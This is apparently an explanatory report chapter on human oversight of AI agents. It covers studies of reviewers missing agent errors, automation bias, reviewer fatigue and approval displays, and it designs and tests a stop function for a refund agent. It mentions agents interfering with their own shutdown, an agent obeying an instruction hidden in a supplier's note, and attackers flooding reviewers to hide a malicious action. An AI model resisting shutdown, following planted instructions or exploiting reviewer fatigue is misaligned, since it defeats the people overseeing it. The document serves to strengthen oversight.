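Nearly all participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) checked the agent's work, whereas a person clicking through prompts may not be checking at all. Thirty-six programmers each used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the visible checks in two, and passed those checks but broke a less obvious requirement in the other two. The researchers had told participants that the visible checks covered only basic functions.

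In the first round of three tasks, participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (28%). After learning how their solutions had performed, they fixed 18 of 35 (51%) in the second round. Participants who missed a defect were usually confident in their work. Of the 43 misses with a confidence rating, 34 (79%) were rated 4 or 5 out of 5.

The researchers traced where attempts failed. Participants went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 attempts, but examined a risk specific to the task in only 40. That examination produced evidence of the defect in 35 attempts. Participants recognised the defect in 30 of those and fixed it in 26. They fixed the defect in two other attempts by other routes.

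One task shows why active participants could still miss a fault. The agent had to write code that keeps a running total of a club member's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant who tested a cancelled charge saw the right answer, so the test did not reveal the fault. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have revealed it, because the code would have shown a balance other than zero. It was easier to ask the agent to "check the code" than to think of that test.

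Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Self-rated beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The tasks were small and their success rates ranged from 8% to 75%, so 28% is not a general catch rate for programmers. The mismatch between confidence and success is a more reliable finding because it appeared in both rounds.

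Overseers missed similar problems outside programming. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each at a large technology company. In the first, participants used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser and lists each step it takes. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. In six runs, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed the estimate, but none of the three reached the right answer.

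### Automation bias among experts

People may also overlook an error because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence against it. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) considers a reading experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest estimate of the bias's effect.

In that experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones.

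More experienced radiologists were misled less often, but wrong suggestions still misled the most experienced group more than half the time. Sánchez cautions against applying the numbers to hospitals, because deployed systems err much less often than 12 times in 40 and no patient depended on the readings. Rarer errors could reduce the problem, but they could also make it worse by giving radiologists less reason to doubt the next suggestion.

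A missing alert can mislead people as much as a wrong one. Sánchez describes a small eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to flag, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. The lack of alerts on the afternoon of the 25 fraudulent claims would likewise have encouraged the refund supervisor to think that nothing was wrong.

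It is less clear that people defer to machines *because* they are machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which identical wrong advice harmed physicians' diagnoses about as much whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested the same question on 1,339 Greek teachers and found that the answer depended on the direction of the error.

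Each teacher saw one piece of student work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers randomly varied whether the mark seemed to come from a colleague or an AI, and whether the work deserved 8 or 2. A list showed which of the five answers were right, so the teacher could work out the fair mark by counting them. The researchers then measured how far the teacher's own mark was from the fair one.

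When the suggested mark was too low, the average distance was 1.38 points under the human label and 1.58 under the AI label. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label added 0.30 points to the distance, or 22%. When the suggested mark was too high, the average distance was 1.93 points under the human label and 1.81 under the AI label, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

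The teachers therefore left sizeable errors under both labels, although finding the right answer took only simple arithmetic. They deferred more to the AI label only when the mark was too low. Their answers to later questions suggest that those who saw the AI as competent were more inclined to let its low marks stand. The experiment involved one decision in a survey and affected no real student. If the pattern carried over to refunds, a supervisor would correct an unfair refusal less fully when it came from the agent than from a colleague, but the source of an undeserved payment would make no clear difference. Since her response may depend on the type of error, the shop should plant both kinds.

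### A simulated reviewer who tires

The drop from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers raises the possibility that asking a person about more actions could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulation. An automated guard gives each action a risk score. Actions below a threshold go ahead, and a person reviews the rest. Lowering the threshold means that fewer dangerous actions bypass the reviewer, but it also gives her more to review. Her chance of stopping a dangerous action after ℓ reviews is

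*r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))*

where C is her capacity, the number of cases she can review before she begins to tire. With a capacity of 25, she stops every dangerous action for the first 25 reviews. After 45 she stops 60%, and from 65 onwards she stops 20%.

Turan ran the model on 125 agent actions, most of them hard to judge, and varied how many went to the reviewer.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to review | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if she reviews everything |
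|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cases | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 cases | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 cases | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, reviewing all actions lets more dangerous ones through than reviewing about two thirds of them. An attacker could also exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. If the guard sends her 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless ones add 44 reviews. With a capacity of 25 reviews, she misses the malicious action about 40% of the time. If the guard sends her only 26% of routine actions, she doesn't tire until the attacker has added about 100. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to cause such fatigue.

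None of these figures comes from observing people. Turan assumed that reviewers tire and chose the rate himself, so the model shows what would happen if reviewers tired in that way. The labels are also one person's judgements. Turan had three AI personas label the same actions as a stand-in for human reviewers, and they agreed only moderately about which were risky.

The model's weakest assumption is that a fresh reviewer never misses anything. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous actions early in their sessions, less than the 20% that Turan's reviewer catches when exhausted. Cutting the workload of a reviewer like Anthropic's testers could at best bring her catch rate back from 5% to 17%, so she would still miss 83%. More prompts could still do harm, as the model predicts, but an organisation with such reviewers has more to gain from helping them catch more when they are fresh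 than from reducing their workload.

### Fewer prompts

According to the *Singapore Consensus*, Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested one way to reduce the number of prompts. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

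One group approved each action individually, another relied on automated review, and a third set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The standing rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but about 60% of the overreaching actions went through, compared with about 40% under individual approval. Total time, including the time to write the rules, was not reliably lower.

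The participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most of the difficult decisions back to them later. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in this group, the participants approved 133 themselves. Having fewer prompts did not make them more careful with those that remained. The experiment shows that reducing prompts can fail when the remaining ones are just as hard to judge, but it does not refute Turan's model, because even 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

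Automated review let through about 46% of the overreaching actions in Yan's experiment, no better than individual approval. This contrasts sharply with Anthropic's result. Yan's participants saw the actions described in plain language, and more than a third of those actions were overreach, so the participants understood more and had more reason to be suspicious. How much better an automated check does than a person evidently depends on the check, the prompts and the kind of mistake.

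### Better displays

An approval request may be hard to judge because it omits the relevant facts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent follows an instruction hidden in a supplier's note and copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, and a reviewer who sees only this request cannot know what the file contains.

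Each of 80 volunteers used one of four displays to make 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests. The first display was an ordinary prompt. The second added the exact details of the action, and the third also included the user's original restriction and a full chronological log. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant events and showed their combined effect, for example that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. It did not indicate whether this broke the user's restriction.

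The last column of the table applies the formula for d′ to the pooled decisions.

| Display | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Median time | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s | 1.26 |
| Exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s | 1.45 |
| Restriction and full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s | 1.60 |
| Combined effect | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s | 1.77 |

Volunteers with better information caught more unsafe requests partly because they were more suspicious, since they also raised more false alarms. But d′, which measures discrimination separately from suspicion, also rose, so they were probably better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones too. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The further gain from organising them could be due to chance. After adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower with the organised display than with the unorganised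 one, with a plausible range from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers with either of these displays approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests.

Half the requests in this study were unsafe, so the reviewers probably caught a larger share of them than they would at work. The reviewers also took about twice as long as with an ordinary prompt. That adds a few minutes a day for the shop's 27 refunds, but would add an hour or more for a programmer who answers hundreds of prompts a day.

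Other displays have mainly made people more confident. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three summaries of a finished task. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, participants identified 39% of the wrong answers, often explaining that the process had seemed reasonable. With a list of requirements and assumptions, they identified 65% but took longer. The tasks differed between displays, so the comparison is rough.

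For their third study, the researchers built the list into a new interface, with links to the evidence and a green tick beside each requirement the agent had apparently met. Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% (35 of 48 judgements) to 77.1% (37 of 48). The detailed results imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the two extra correct judgements came from accepting more of the right answers.

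Those who caught a wrong answer did so faster, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But among those who accepted a wrong answer, average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. Overseers asked whether the new display helped would probably have said that it did. In Hossain and colleagues' study, by contrast, confidence matched accuracy better with the fuller displays, perhaps because those displays left the judgement to the reviewer, whereas the green ticks gave a verdict that was sometimes wrong.

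### Warnings, training and feedback

Telling people how often a system errs takes almost no effort. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked 175 students to classify tissue images by whether dark or light cells predominated. A supposed AI suggested an answer for each image. It was always wrong on one type of image, with a 40/60 split, and right on the rest.

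Students who were told nothing about the system's reliability misclassified 29% of those images. The error rate was 20% among students told that 80% of the system's suggestions were correct, and 13% among those told that 20% were wrong, although the two statements are equivalent. Only the difference between students warned about errors and those told nothing was statistically clear, and only in the second half of the assisted task. The warning didn't make students reject good suggestions more often, so it improved their judgment rather than making them more suspicious of all suggestions.

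The students who received no information followed the bad suggestions most often, even though they later estimated the error rate at 22%, closer to the true 17% than either other group's estimate. Awareness alone therefore does not explain the result. In the third experiment, people who had a warning and AI help made more errors than people with no AI help. The warning removed only part of the harm that the biased system did to its reviewers' judgement, on a task simple enough for them to do well alone.

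The evidence on training is thinner. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in using AI. Half received a language model's suggestions unaltered, and half received suggestions with serious errors planted in three of six cases. The physicians given the planted errors reasoned less accurately, so the course did not make them immune. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

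Showing people what they missed looks more promising. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed 28% of silent defects before seeing their results and 51% afterward. They improved by choosing better tests rather than running more. But every participant received the feedback, so practice may account for some of the gain. The feedback also barely changed their confidence.

An obvious failure had a briefer effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task whose code had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so this is a hint at most. If the result holds up, an occasional planted error would keep an overseer alert for little longer than the next case.

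### Whether people should approve single actions at all

These experiments could be read as a case for people to stop approving individual actions. Auto mode's catch rate stayed level regardless of session length, and a tester's refusal added almost nothing to it. Hossain and colleagues also let their monitoring software decide which actions to allow, without a reviewer. For one agent, this reduced unsafe effects from 43.3% to 5.0% with little disruption to legitimate work. People could then review the agent's plans, which Claude Code users reject far more often than single commands, or look for patterns across many cases.

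This reading relies heavily on the automated check, which would still have missed 11% of the dangerous commands, as Willison points out in his blog post on the study. Anthropic recommends that people manually review high-stakes changes to production systems. That advice is hard to reconcile with the testers' catch rate of 13.6%, unless people review such changes much more carefully than the testers reviewed their prompts.

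The other reading is that the experiments tested a bad form of oversight. The 1,053 testers had no stake in the project and no preparation for oversight, so they would not count as overseers under the definition in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, which requires systematic preparation. Hossain and colleagues' first display left out the facts that made a request unsafe, and reviewers caught a larger share of unsafe requests when they received those facts.

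For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave small groups 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI tended to go wrong and to concentrate on borderline cases.

However, poor prompts cannot be the whole explanation. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study had the code, the requirements and the means to run tests, yet they still missed about half the silent defects after feedback. The radiologists were doing their own job with the image in front of them. The experiments give good reason not to accept an approval alone as evidence that someone could have intervened, but they offer much less support for any particular replacement, because none of them measured a trained overseer responding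 to alerts on a live system against a deadline.

A more radical change would be to have the person judge before she sees the machine's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) examines an arrangement in which a person and an AI decide independently and a second person settles any disagreement. If each person is right with probability *p* and the AI with probability *q*, the chance of a correct result is

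*pq + p(1 − q)p + (1 − p)qp*

The three terms cover the cases in which both are right at first, only the person is right, and only the AI is right. If *p* is 80% and *q* is 90%, the combined accuracy is 92.8%, better than either alone, and the second person has to look at only 26% of cases. This calculation assumes that their mistakes are unrelated, which would not be true for a photograph that deceives everyone. The method also requires a person to judge every case in full. The shop could manage that for 27 refunds a day, but a programmer could not do it for every command an agent runs.

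Whichever arrangement the shop chooses, it can measure how reliably its own supervisor catches errors. If she must stop nine out of ten planted errors within sixteen minutes, the 20 wrong refunds are too few to show that she meets the standard. Even if she stopped them all in time, the shop could rule out only catch rates below 86%. To rule out rates below 90%, it would need 29 catches in a row, because a supervisor with a 90% catch rate would manage that just under 5% of the time (0.9²⁹). If she missed one, it would need 46 planted errors. Planting them all in one week would give her unusually good reason to be suspicious. At one planted error per 100 refunds, 29 would take about fifteen weeks.

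## Testing the stop function and rehearsing its use

A supervisor who catches 29 planted errors in a row has shown that she can recognise and refuse bad refunds. But if the agent starts paying bad refunds faster than she can review them, she has to halt it, perhaps with a stop function she has never used. Some experiments have found AI models interfering with their own shutdown, so the stop function must work without the model's cooperation, by acting on things outside the model such as the action gate, the agent's logins and the computers it runs on.

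### What a stop has to reach

Halting the model prevents new requests, but it doesn't stop work that earlier requests started. The refund agent may have launched a script that works through 300 orders, or passed part of the work to a second agent, and either would keep running after the refund agent stops.

| Step | What could continue without it | How the shop can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the model | New requests | Send the agent a case and confirm that no tool call follows |
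| Withdraw its credentials | Requests from any program that holds its login | Try each login after the stop |
| End its processes and sub-agents | A script working through a list of orders | Start a harmless script first and see whether it survives |
| Cancel queued actions | Refunds waiting for the 18:00 batch | Queue a one-cent refund to the shop's own card |
| Reach a safe state | Cases left half done | Stop the agent between two linked steps and inspect the records |

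The order matters. If the supervisor empties the payment queue before she withdraws the credentials, a surviving script can fill it again.

A halted system is in a safe state if it does no further harm and has left nothing dangerous half done. An agent that issues refunds can reach this state fairly easily, because customers can wait. But if the agent marks an order as refunded before it pays the customer, a stop between the two steps leaves her without the refund while the shop's records show that she has been paid.

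Other systems cannot simply be switched off. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, distinguishes passive protection, such as cutting the power, from active protection, such as emergency cooling, which needs power and supplies to keep working. An agent halfway through moving customer records between two databases also needs active protection, because something has to finish the move or restore the old records after the agent has stopped.

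HSE also expects a protection system to indicate that it has carried out the necessary actions. The supervisor needs to know that payments have stopped, so a light that confirms only that someone pressed the button is not enough. A protective trip also should not reset itself without good justification. Many companies run software that automatically restarts crashed programs, and it could restart a halted agent within seconds.

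### Pausing, overriding, reversing and shutting down

A pause suspends the agent so that it can resume later. An override replaces one decision, for example when the supervisor changes a refund from €160 to €40 and lets the agent continue. A reversal undoes an action that has taken effect, and a shutdown ends the agent's operation until somebody restarts it. These functions are not interchangeable, so after a bad refund a supervisor may need both a reversal to recover the money and a shutdown to prevent another.

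Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, ranks interventions in six levels by how much mental effort they take. The easiest is interrupting a process or rejecting a decision. Taking manual control is harder, and temporarily changing the system's data, thresholds or rules is harder still. The top three levels are experimenting with such changes, making them for future cases, and managing their side effects on other processes. Herrmann derived the ranking from a theory of how people plan their actions and did not test it, but it suggests that a supervisor in an emergency should need only a single action and should not have to edit a rule.

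Herrmann also argues that when restarting is slow and costly, people avoid using an emergency stop and let a process run even if they have doubts about it. He proposes a button that interrupts the system for a limited time. Some truck drivers, for instance, switch off their brake assistant near motorway entrances because merging cars trigger unwanted braking, and then forget to switch it back on. A button that suspended the assistant for a preset time would solve this.

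Automatic resumption suits a brake assistant because driving without it is dangerous. A runaway refund agent is dangerous while it is running, so a person should find the cause before it resumes. A quick restart would still help the shop, because the supervisor might pause refunds for ten minutes over one odd case but probably wouldn't if restarting the agent took half a day. The shop should therefore time the restart as well as the stop.

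### The time available

To test whether an overseer could stop the system in time, it helps to separate what the person does from how long the machinery then takes:

*detection + decision + action + time to take effect < time to irreversible harm*

Suppose the gate's daily total has failed, the provider pays each refund immediately instead of in a batch, and the agent issues a €200 refund every 10 seconds. If the whole response takes four minutes, the agent issues 24 refunds and the shop loses €4,800. If the supervisor is away from her computer, the response takes sixteen minutes and the shop loses €19,200.

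Now suppose the provider holds every refund for an hour before paying it. After four minutes, the oldest refund still has 56 minutes to wait, so the supervisor can recover all €4,800. With a response time of R minutes and a hold of H minutes, the loss is

*€1,200 × max(0, R − H)*

A response that takes 90 minutes would therefore still cost €36,000.

This formula assumes that cancelling takes no time. If the supervisor needs a minute to cancel each refund, she can cancel 24 within the hour. After a sixteen-minute response she would have 96 to cancel, and the last would go out before she reached it. The shop needs a way to cancel all waiting refunds at once.

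Engineers in chemical plants also compare the time a process allows for a response with the time an operator needs. Akintoye and Harrow write in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* that this comparison too often gets little attention. A staffing method published by HSE (2001) applies it to an operator who leaves the control room. Assessors ask how long he can be away and whether a situation could become unrecoverable in less time. They also ask how an alarm would reach him and what would happen if he were delayed, for instance by a fall. If no alarm can reach him, the plant fails the assessment. The shop could ask the same questions about its supervisor's lunch break.

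### Hidden faults and the proof test

When a tool in daily use breaks, somebody notices. A broken stop function can go unnoticed until a test or an emergency. Emergency valves have the same problem, and engineers deal with it through a proof test, a periodic test meant to reveal hidden faults. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* gives a simplified formula from IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems:

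*average probability of failure on demand ≈ failure rate × test interval ÷ 2*

The formula divides by two because a fault arises, on average, halfway between two tests, so it lasts for half the interval. Suppose the shop's stop function breaks on average once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. With yearly tests, each fault lasts six months on average, so the function is out of order 5% of the time. Monthly tests reduce this to about 0.4%.

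The formula applies only if repairs are quick and there is no more than one emergency a year and no more than two for each proof test. HSE adds that emergencies should be much rarer than tests. Otherwise, an emergency may well reveal a fault before a test does.

If a test covers only part of the function, the rest can deteriorate unnoticed. HSE gives the example of a valve that has 0.016 dangerous failures a year and is fully tested every four years, which gives it a 3.2% probability of failing when needed. Moving the valve part of the way every three months detects some of the faults and cuts the probability to 1.5%. But even an hourly partial test would only cut it to 1.4%, because the other faults could still go undetected for up to four years.

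For the shop, a partial test might consist of pressing the button and checking that the agent falls silent. Suppose 0.04 of the 0.1 failures a year affect the cancellation of queued payments, which the shop tests yearly, while it tests everything else monthly. The result is

*0.04 × 1 ÷ 2 + 0.06 × 1/12 ÷ 2 = 2.25%*

That is more than five times the figure for a full monthly test.

HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* explains why tests leave gaps in practice. Some tests would destroy the component, as with canisters of explosion-suppressing powder. Others would endanger workers or cannot be done while the plant is running. An organisation may be similarly reluctant to withdraw a working AI agent's credentials during business hours. If it tests the stop function on a copy instead, it will not find out whether the function can revoke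 the real agent's credentials.

The formula only partly carries over to software. A valve can fail at random, but software mostly breaks when somebody changes it or something it depends on. For example, if a developer gives the agent a new payment tool, the stop function may not cover that tool. The shop should therefore run the test after every change as well as at fixed intervals.

The shop also has little evidence for the stop function's failure rate. Plant engineers have records of many similar valves, but the shop has only one stop function. By the same reasoning as for clean test records, a year without a failure rules out only rates above about three a year. At three failures a year, the stop function would have about a 12% chance of failing when needed, even with monthly tests. To support a rate of 0.1 failures a year, the shop would need 30 years without a failure. A supplier that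 sold the same stop function to 30 shops could collect that much evidence in one year if the shops used it in the same way and reported their failures.

### Finding the weakest link

A working stop function is only the last of the things that have to go right. The probability that an overseer stops the system in time is a product:

*P(notice) × P(decide correctly) × P(act in time) × P(stop works)*

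Each factor after the first is the probability that its step succeeds, given that the earlier steps succeeded. The last factor in the table comes from the proof-test example, and the other figures are invented.

| Arrangement | Notice | Decide | Act in time | Stop works | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly tests | 50% | 90% | 90% | 95% | 38% |
| Monthly tests | 50% | 90% | 90% | 99.6% | 40% |
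| Yearly tests and better alerts | 80% | 90% | 90% | 95% | 62% |

The product can never exceed its smallest factor. In this example, half of all emergencies go unnoticed, so testing more often raises the product by only two percentage points. A perfect record of monthly stop tests shows that the last factor is high but doesn't measure the other three.

In industrial safety, the operator is usually more likely to fail than the equipment. HSE's *Control systems* says that an operator in a well-designed system typically has a 1 in 10 probability of failing to take the correct action. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, 1 in 100 may be achievable. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* describes a low-integrity class of alarm functions that can be credited with reducing risk by a factor of ten at most. A stop function with a 0.4% probability of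 failure is about 24 times less likely to fail than the typical operator.

These are planning assumptions, not measurements, and they are far more favourable than the catch rates in most of the experiments on overseers. But the tasks differ. An alarm alerts a plant operator to a problem, whereas the testers who approved dangerous commands had to find the danger themselves among routine prompts. For safety-related alarms, the guidance HSE cites also calls for a written response that is "simple, obvious and invariant", and for training in it.

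The shop could make its supervisor's task more like the plant operator's by defining an alert and a response in advance. For example, if the agent issues more than five refunds in a minute, she pauses it before investigating. With such a rule, she needs little judgement to decide when to pause the agent.

One fault can disable several parts of the stop process at once. If a runaway agent overloads the server that also sends the alerts and runs the stop button, the alerts and the button may fail together. A stop test run when the server is lightly loaded would not reveal this. HSE therefore expects protective systems to be independent of the systems they protect against, and wants any shared power supplies, equipment or staff taken into account.

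The gate could also pause the agent automatically when refunds come too fast, which would remove the person from the first three links. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2017) argues for keeping a person in process plants because people can diagnose false alarms and so prevent needless shutdowns. That matters a great deal in a refinery, but a needless pause in the shop delays only a few refunds. It therefore makes sense for the gate to pause the agent automatically and for the supervisor to decide when it resumes.

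### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its automated order router malfunctioned and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission describes what happened in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

A technician had failed to copy new code to one of the router's eight servers. On that server, a setting reused by the new code activated an old function that could no longer detect when an order was complete. The router sent out millions of orders to fill 212 customer orders, which led to 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. The firm lost an average of roughly $10 million per minute while the router ran.

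Staff had several chances to notice the problem. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails identifying the error. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. Their monitoring tool did not display that limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

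Knight had no procedures for halting the router when it malfunctioned or for guiding staff through a serious incident. Its technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers began making the same error as the eighth. The SEC concluded that staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

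When Knight reviewed its controls the year before, it mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Proof tests have the same limitation, since they can show that a stop function works but not that the organisation lacks one it needs.

*Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), a post on the web operations blog Kitchen Soap, warns against reading the SEC's order as a post-mortem. The order sets out breaches of a rule, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. It does not explain why the staff's choices made sense to them at the time. They may have thought that a quick repair would cost less than leaving the market. A written instruction might not have changed their minds, and Knight could have used rehearsals to find out whether it would.

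### Kill functions for trading algorithms

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue. A firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so that it can withdraw some orders and leave the rest.

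The regulation covers much of the chain from noticing to stopping:

- Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of the event.
- After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system must switch off automatically until a designated member of staff re-enables it.
- Compliance staff must be able to reach someone with access to the kill function at all times, or have access themselves.
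- The firm must periodically test whether staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency, including outside trading hours.
- The firm must have a policy on when to use the kill function, and a way to manage the orders and positions that remain afterwards.
- It must be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market, and must test its continuity arrangements every year.

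The firm must also validate its trading systems and how it governs them every year. Its risk managers write a report, its internal auditors, if it has them, check the report, and senior management approves it. As part of this validation, the firm tests whether its systems and controls, including the kill function, can withstand twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months.

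This requires much more than having a button, but the evidence has gaps. The alert must come within five seconds, but the human response only has to be timely, so a firm could pass its validation without measuring how long its staff take to use the kill function. The firm also validates itself, and Knight's experience shows how a self-assessment can miss the most important fault.

Doubling the normal peak may also be too mild a test. If the refund agent issued 60 refunds on its busiest day, a test with 120 would not show how the alerts and the stop function perform when a fault makes it issue 360 an hour.

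### Tests for nuclear operators

A reactor operator may work for years without a serious emergency, so her ordinary record contains little evidence of how she would handle one. US federal regulations require her to demonstrate that ability repeatedly. Under *Subpart F—Licenses* (eCFR), every licensed operator must pass an operating test each year and complete a requalification programme of at most two years, which includes a comprehensive written examination.

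Every year, operators in the programme practise shutting down the plant and responding to a loss of coolant or electrical power. They practise for other events every two years, including a malfunction of an automatic system that affects the nuclear reaction. They can use a simulator, but it must behave like their plant and have similar controls. A licence is valid for only one facility, much as evidence about an AI agent holds for only one configuration.

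Operators also have to keep in practice. An operator who has not worked at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts in a quarter must complete 40 hours under supervision before she resumes her duties. The plant keeps her examination papers, answers and results until her licence is renewed, so inspectors can see what she got wrong even if she passed. Under Part 53 of the same regulations (eCFR), an operator who fails the examination must stay off duty until she has completed any necessary retraining and passed a retake.

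The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) interprets "annual" as at least once in every calendar year, so an operator tested in January of one year and December of the next could go almost 23 months between tests.

The operators know when they are being tested, and a simulated emergency can't reproduce the fear or confusion of a real one. Even so, the tests record how a named person responded to a known fault, using the controls she would really use. The approval logs of AI systems lack this kind of evidence.

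### A drill for the refund agent

The shop can test its machinery separately from rehearsing its staff, because the machinery test takes little effort. A script could run every night after refunds close at 20:00. It would start a harmless process, queue a one-cent refund to the shop's own card, trigger the stop, and check each step in the first table. If the script tested every part of the stop function, and the function failed at a rate of 0.1 a year, the probability that it would fail when needed would be just over 0.01%. The other links would then account for almost all the remaining risk.

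To rehearse the human response, someone other than the supervisor simulates a runaway agent without warning her. The agent runs in a realistic copy of the shop's systems, and all its refunds go to the shop's own card. The alert reaches the supervisor through the usual channel. The shop records when the first bad refund went out, when the alert arrived, when she opened it, when she pressed stop and when the last payment left the queue. In one imaginary drill, the times might look like this:

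| Event | Time since the first bad refund |
|---|---|
| Alert arrives | 1 minute |
| Supervisor opens it | 9 minutes |
| Supervisor presses stop | 11 minutes |
| Last refund leaves the gate | 12 minutes |
| Payment queue is empty | 31 minutes |

With a one-hour hold, the shop would have recovered all the money with 29 minutes to spare. The table shows the most room for improvement in emptying the queue, which took 19 minutes, and opening the alert, which took eight. The decision took only two minutes, so training the supervisor to decide faster would achieve very little.

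Some drills should take place at awkward times, such as during her lunch break, on her deputy's first day or when a sale has filled the queue. By the formula for clean test records, twelve successful monthly drills would rule out only failure rates above about 22%, so drills in the first year are more useful for finding faults than for proving reliability.

Drills can also cause accidents. In October 2011, Knight used test data in a weekend disaster recovery exercise. When the market opened on Monday, one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using the data, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Every drill should end with a check that no test settings, test accounts or simulated agents remain.

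### Agents that are too fast, and actions that nobody can undo

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, doubt that traditional tools will work for AI agents. They argue that a kill switch requires somebody to specify in advance the events that trigger it, which is often impossible for an agent that acts in new situations. Rolling a system back requires a defined safe state to return to, and an irreversible action may leave none. They add that agents can work at superhuman speed and that close oversight can defeat the purpose of using them.

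The argument about foreseeing events applies only to automatic switches, since a person can press stop over something nobody predicted. Even an automatic switch doesn't have to recognise the cause of a problem. As an example of a control that Knight lacked, the SEC cited a comparison of the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. Such a comparison could have exposed the fault without anyone foreseeing the forgotten server. A limit on refunds per minute works in the same way. But neither would detect harm that comes in a normal quantity, such as a single email that sends a customer's file to the wrong person.

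That email also illustrates the stronger part of the objection. Unlike deleting a file, which can be restored from a backup, disclosing information to a stranger can't be undone once he has read it. The harm becomes irreversible almost immediately, so no human can respond in time. Holding outgoing emails for ten minutes would help, but only if a person or an automated system checks them during the delay. The European kill function has a similar limit, because it can cancel unexecuted orders but can't undo completed trades.

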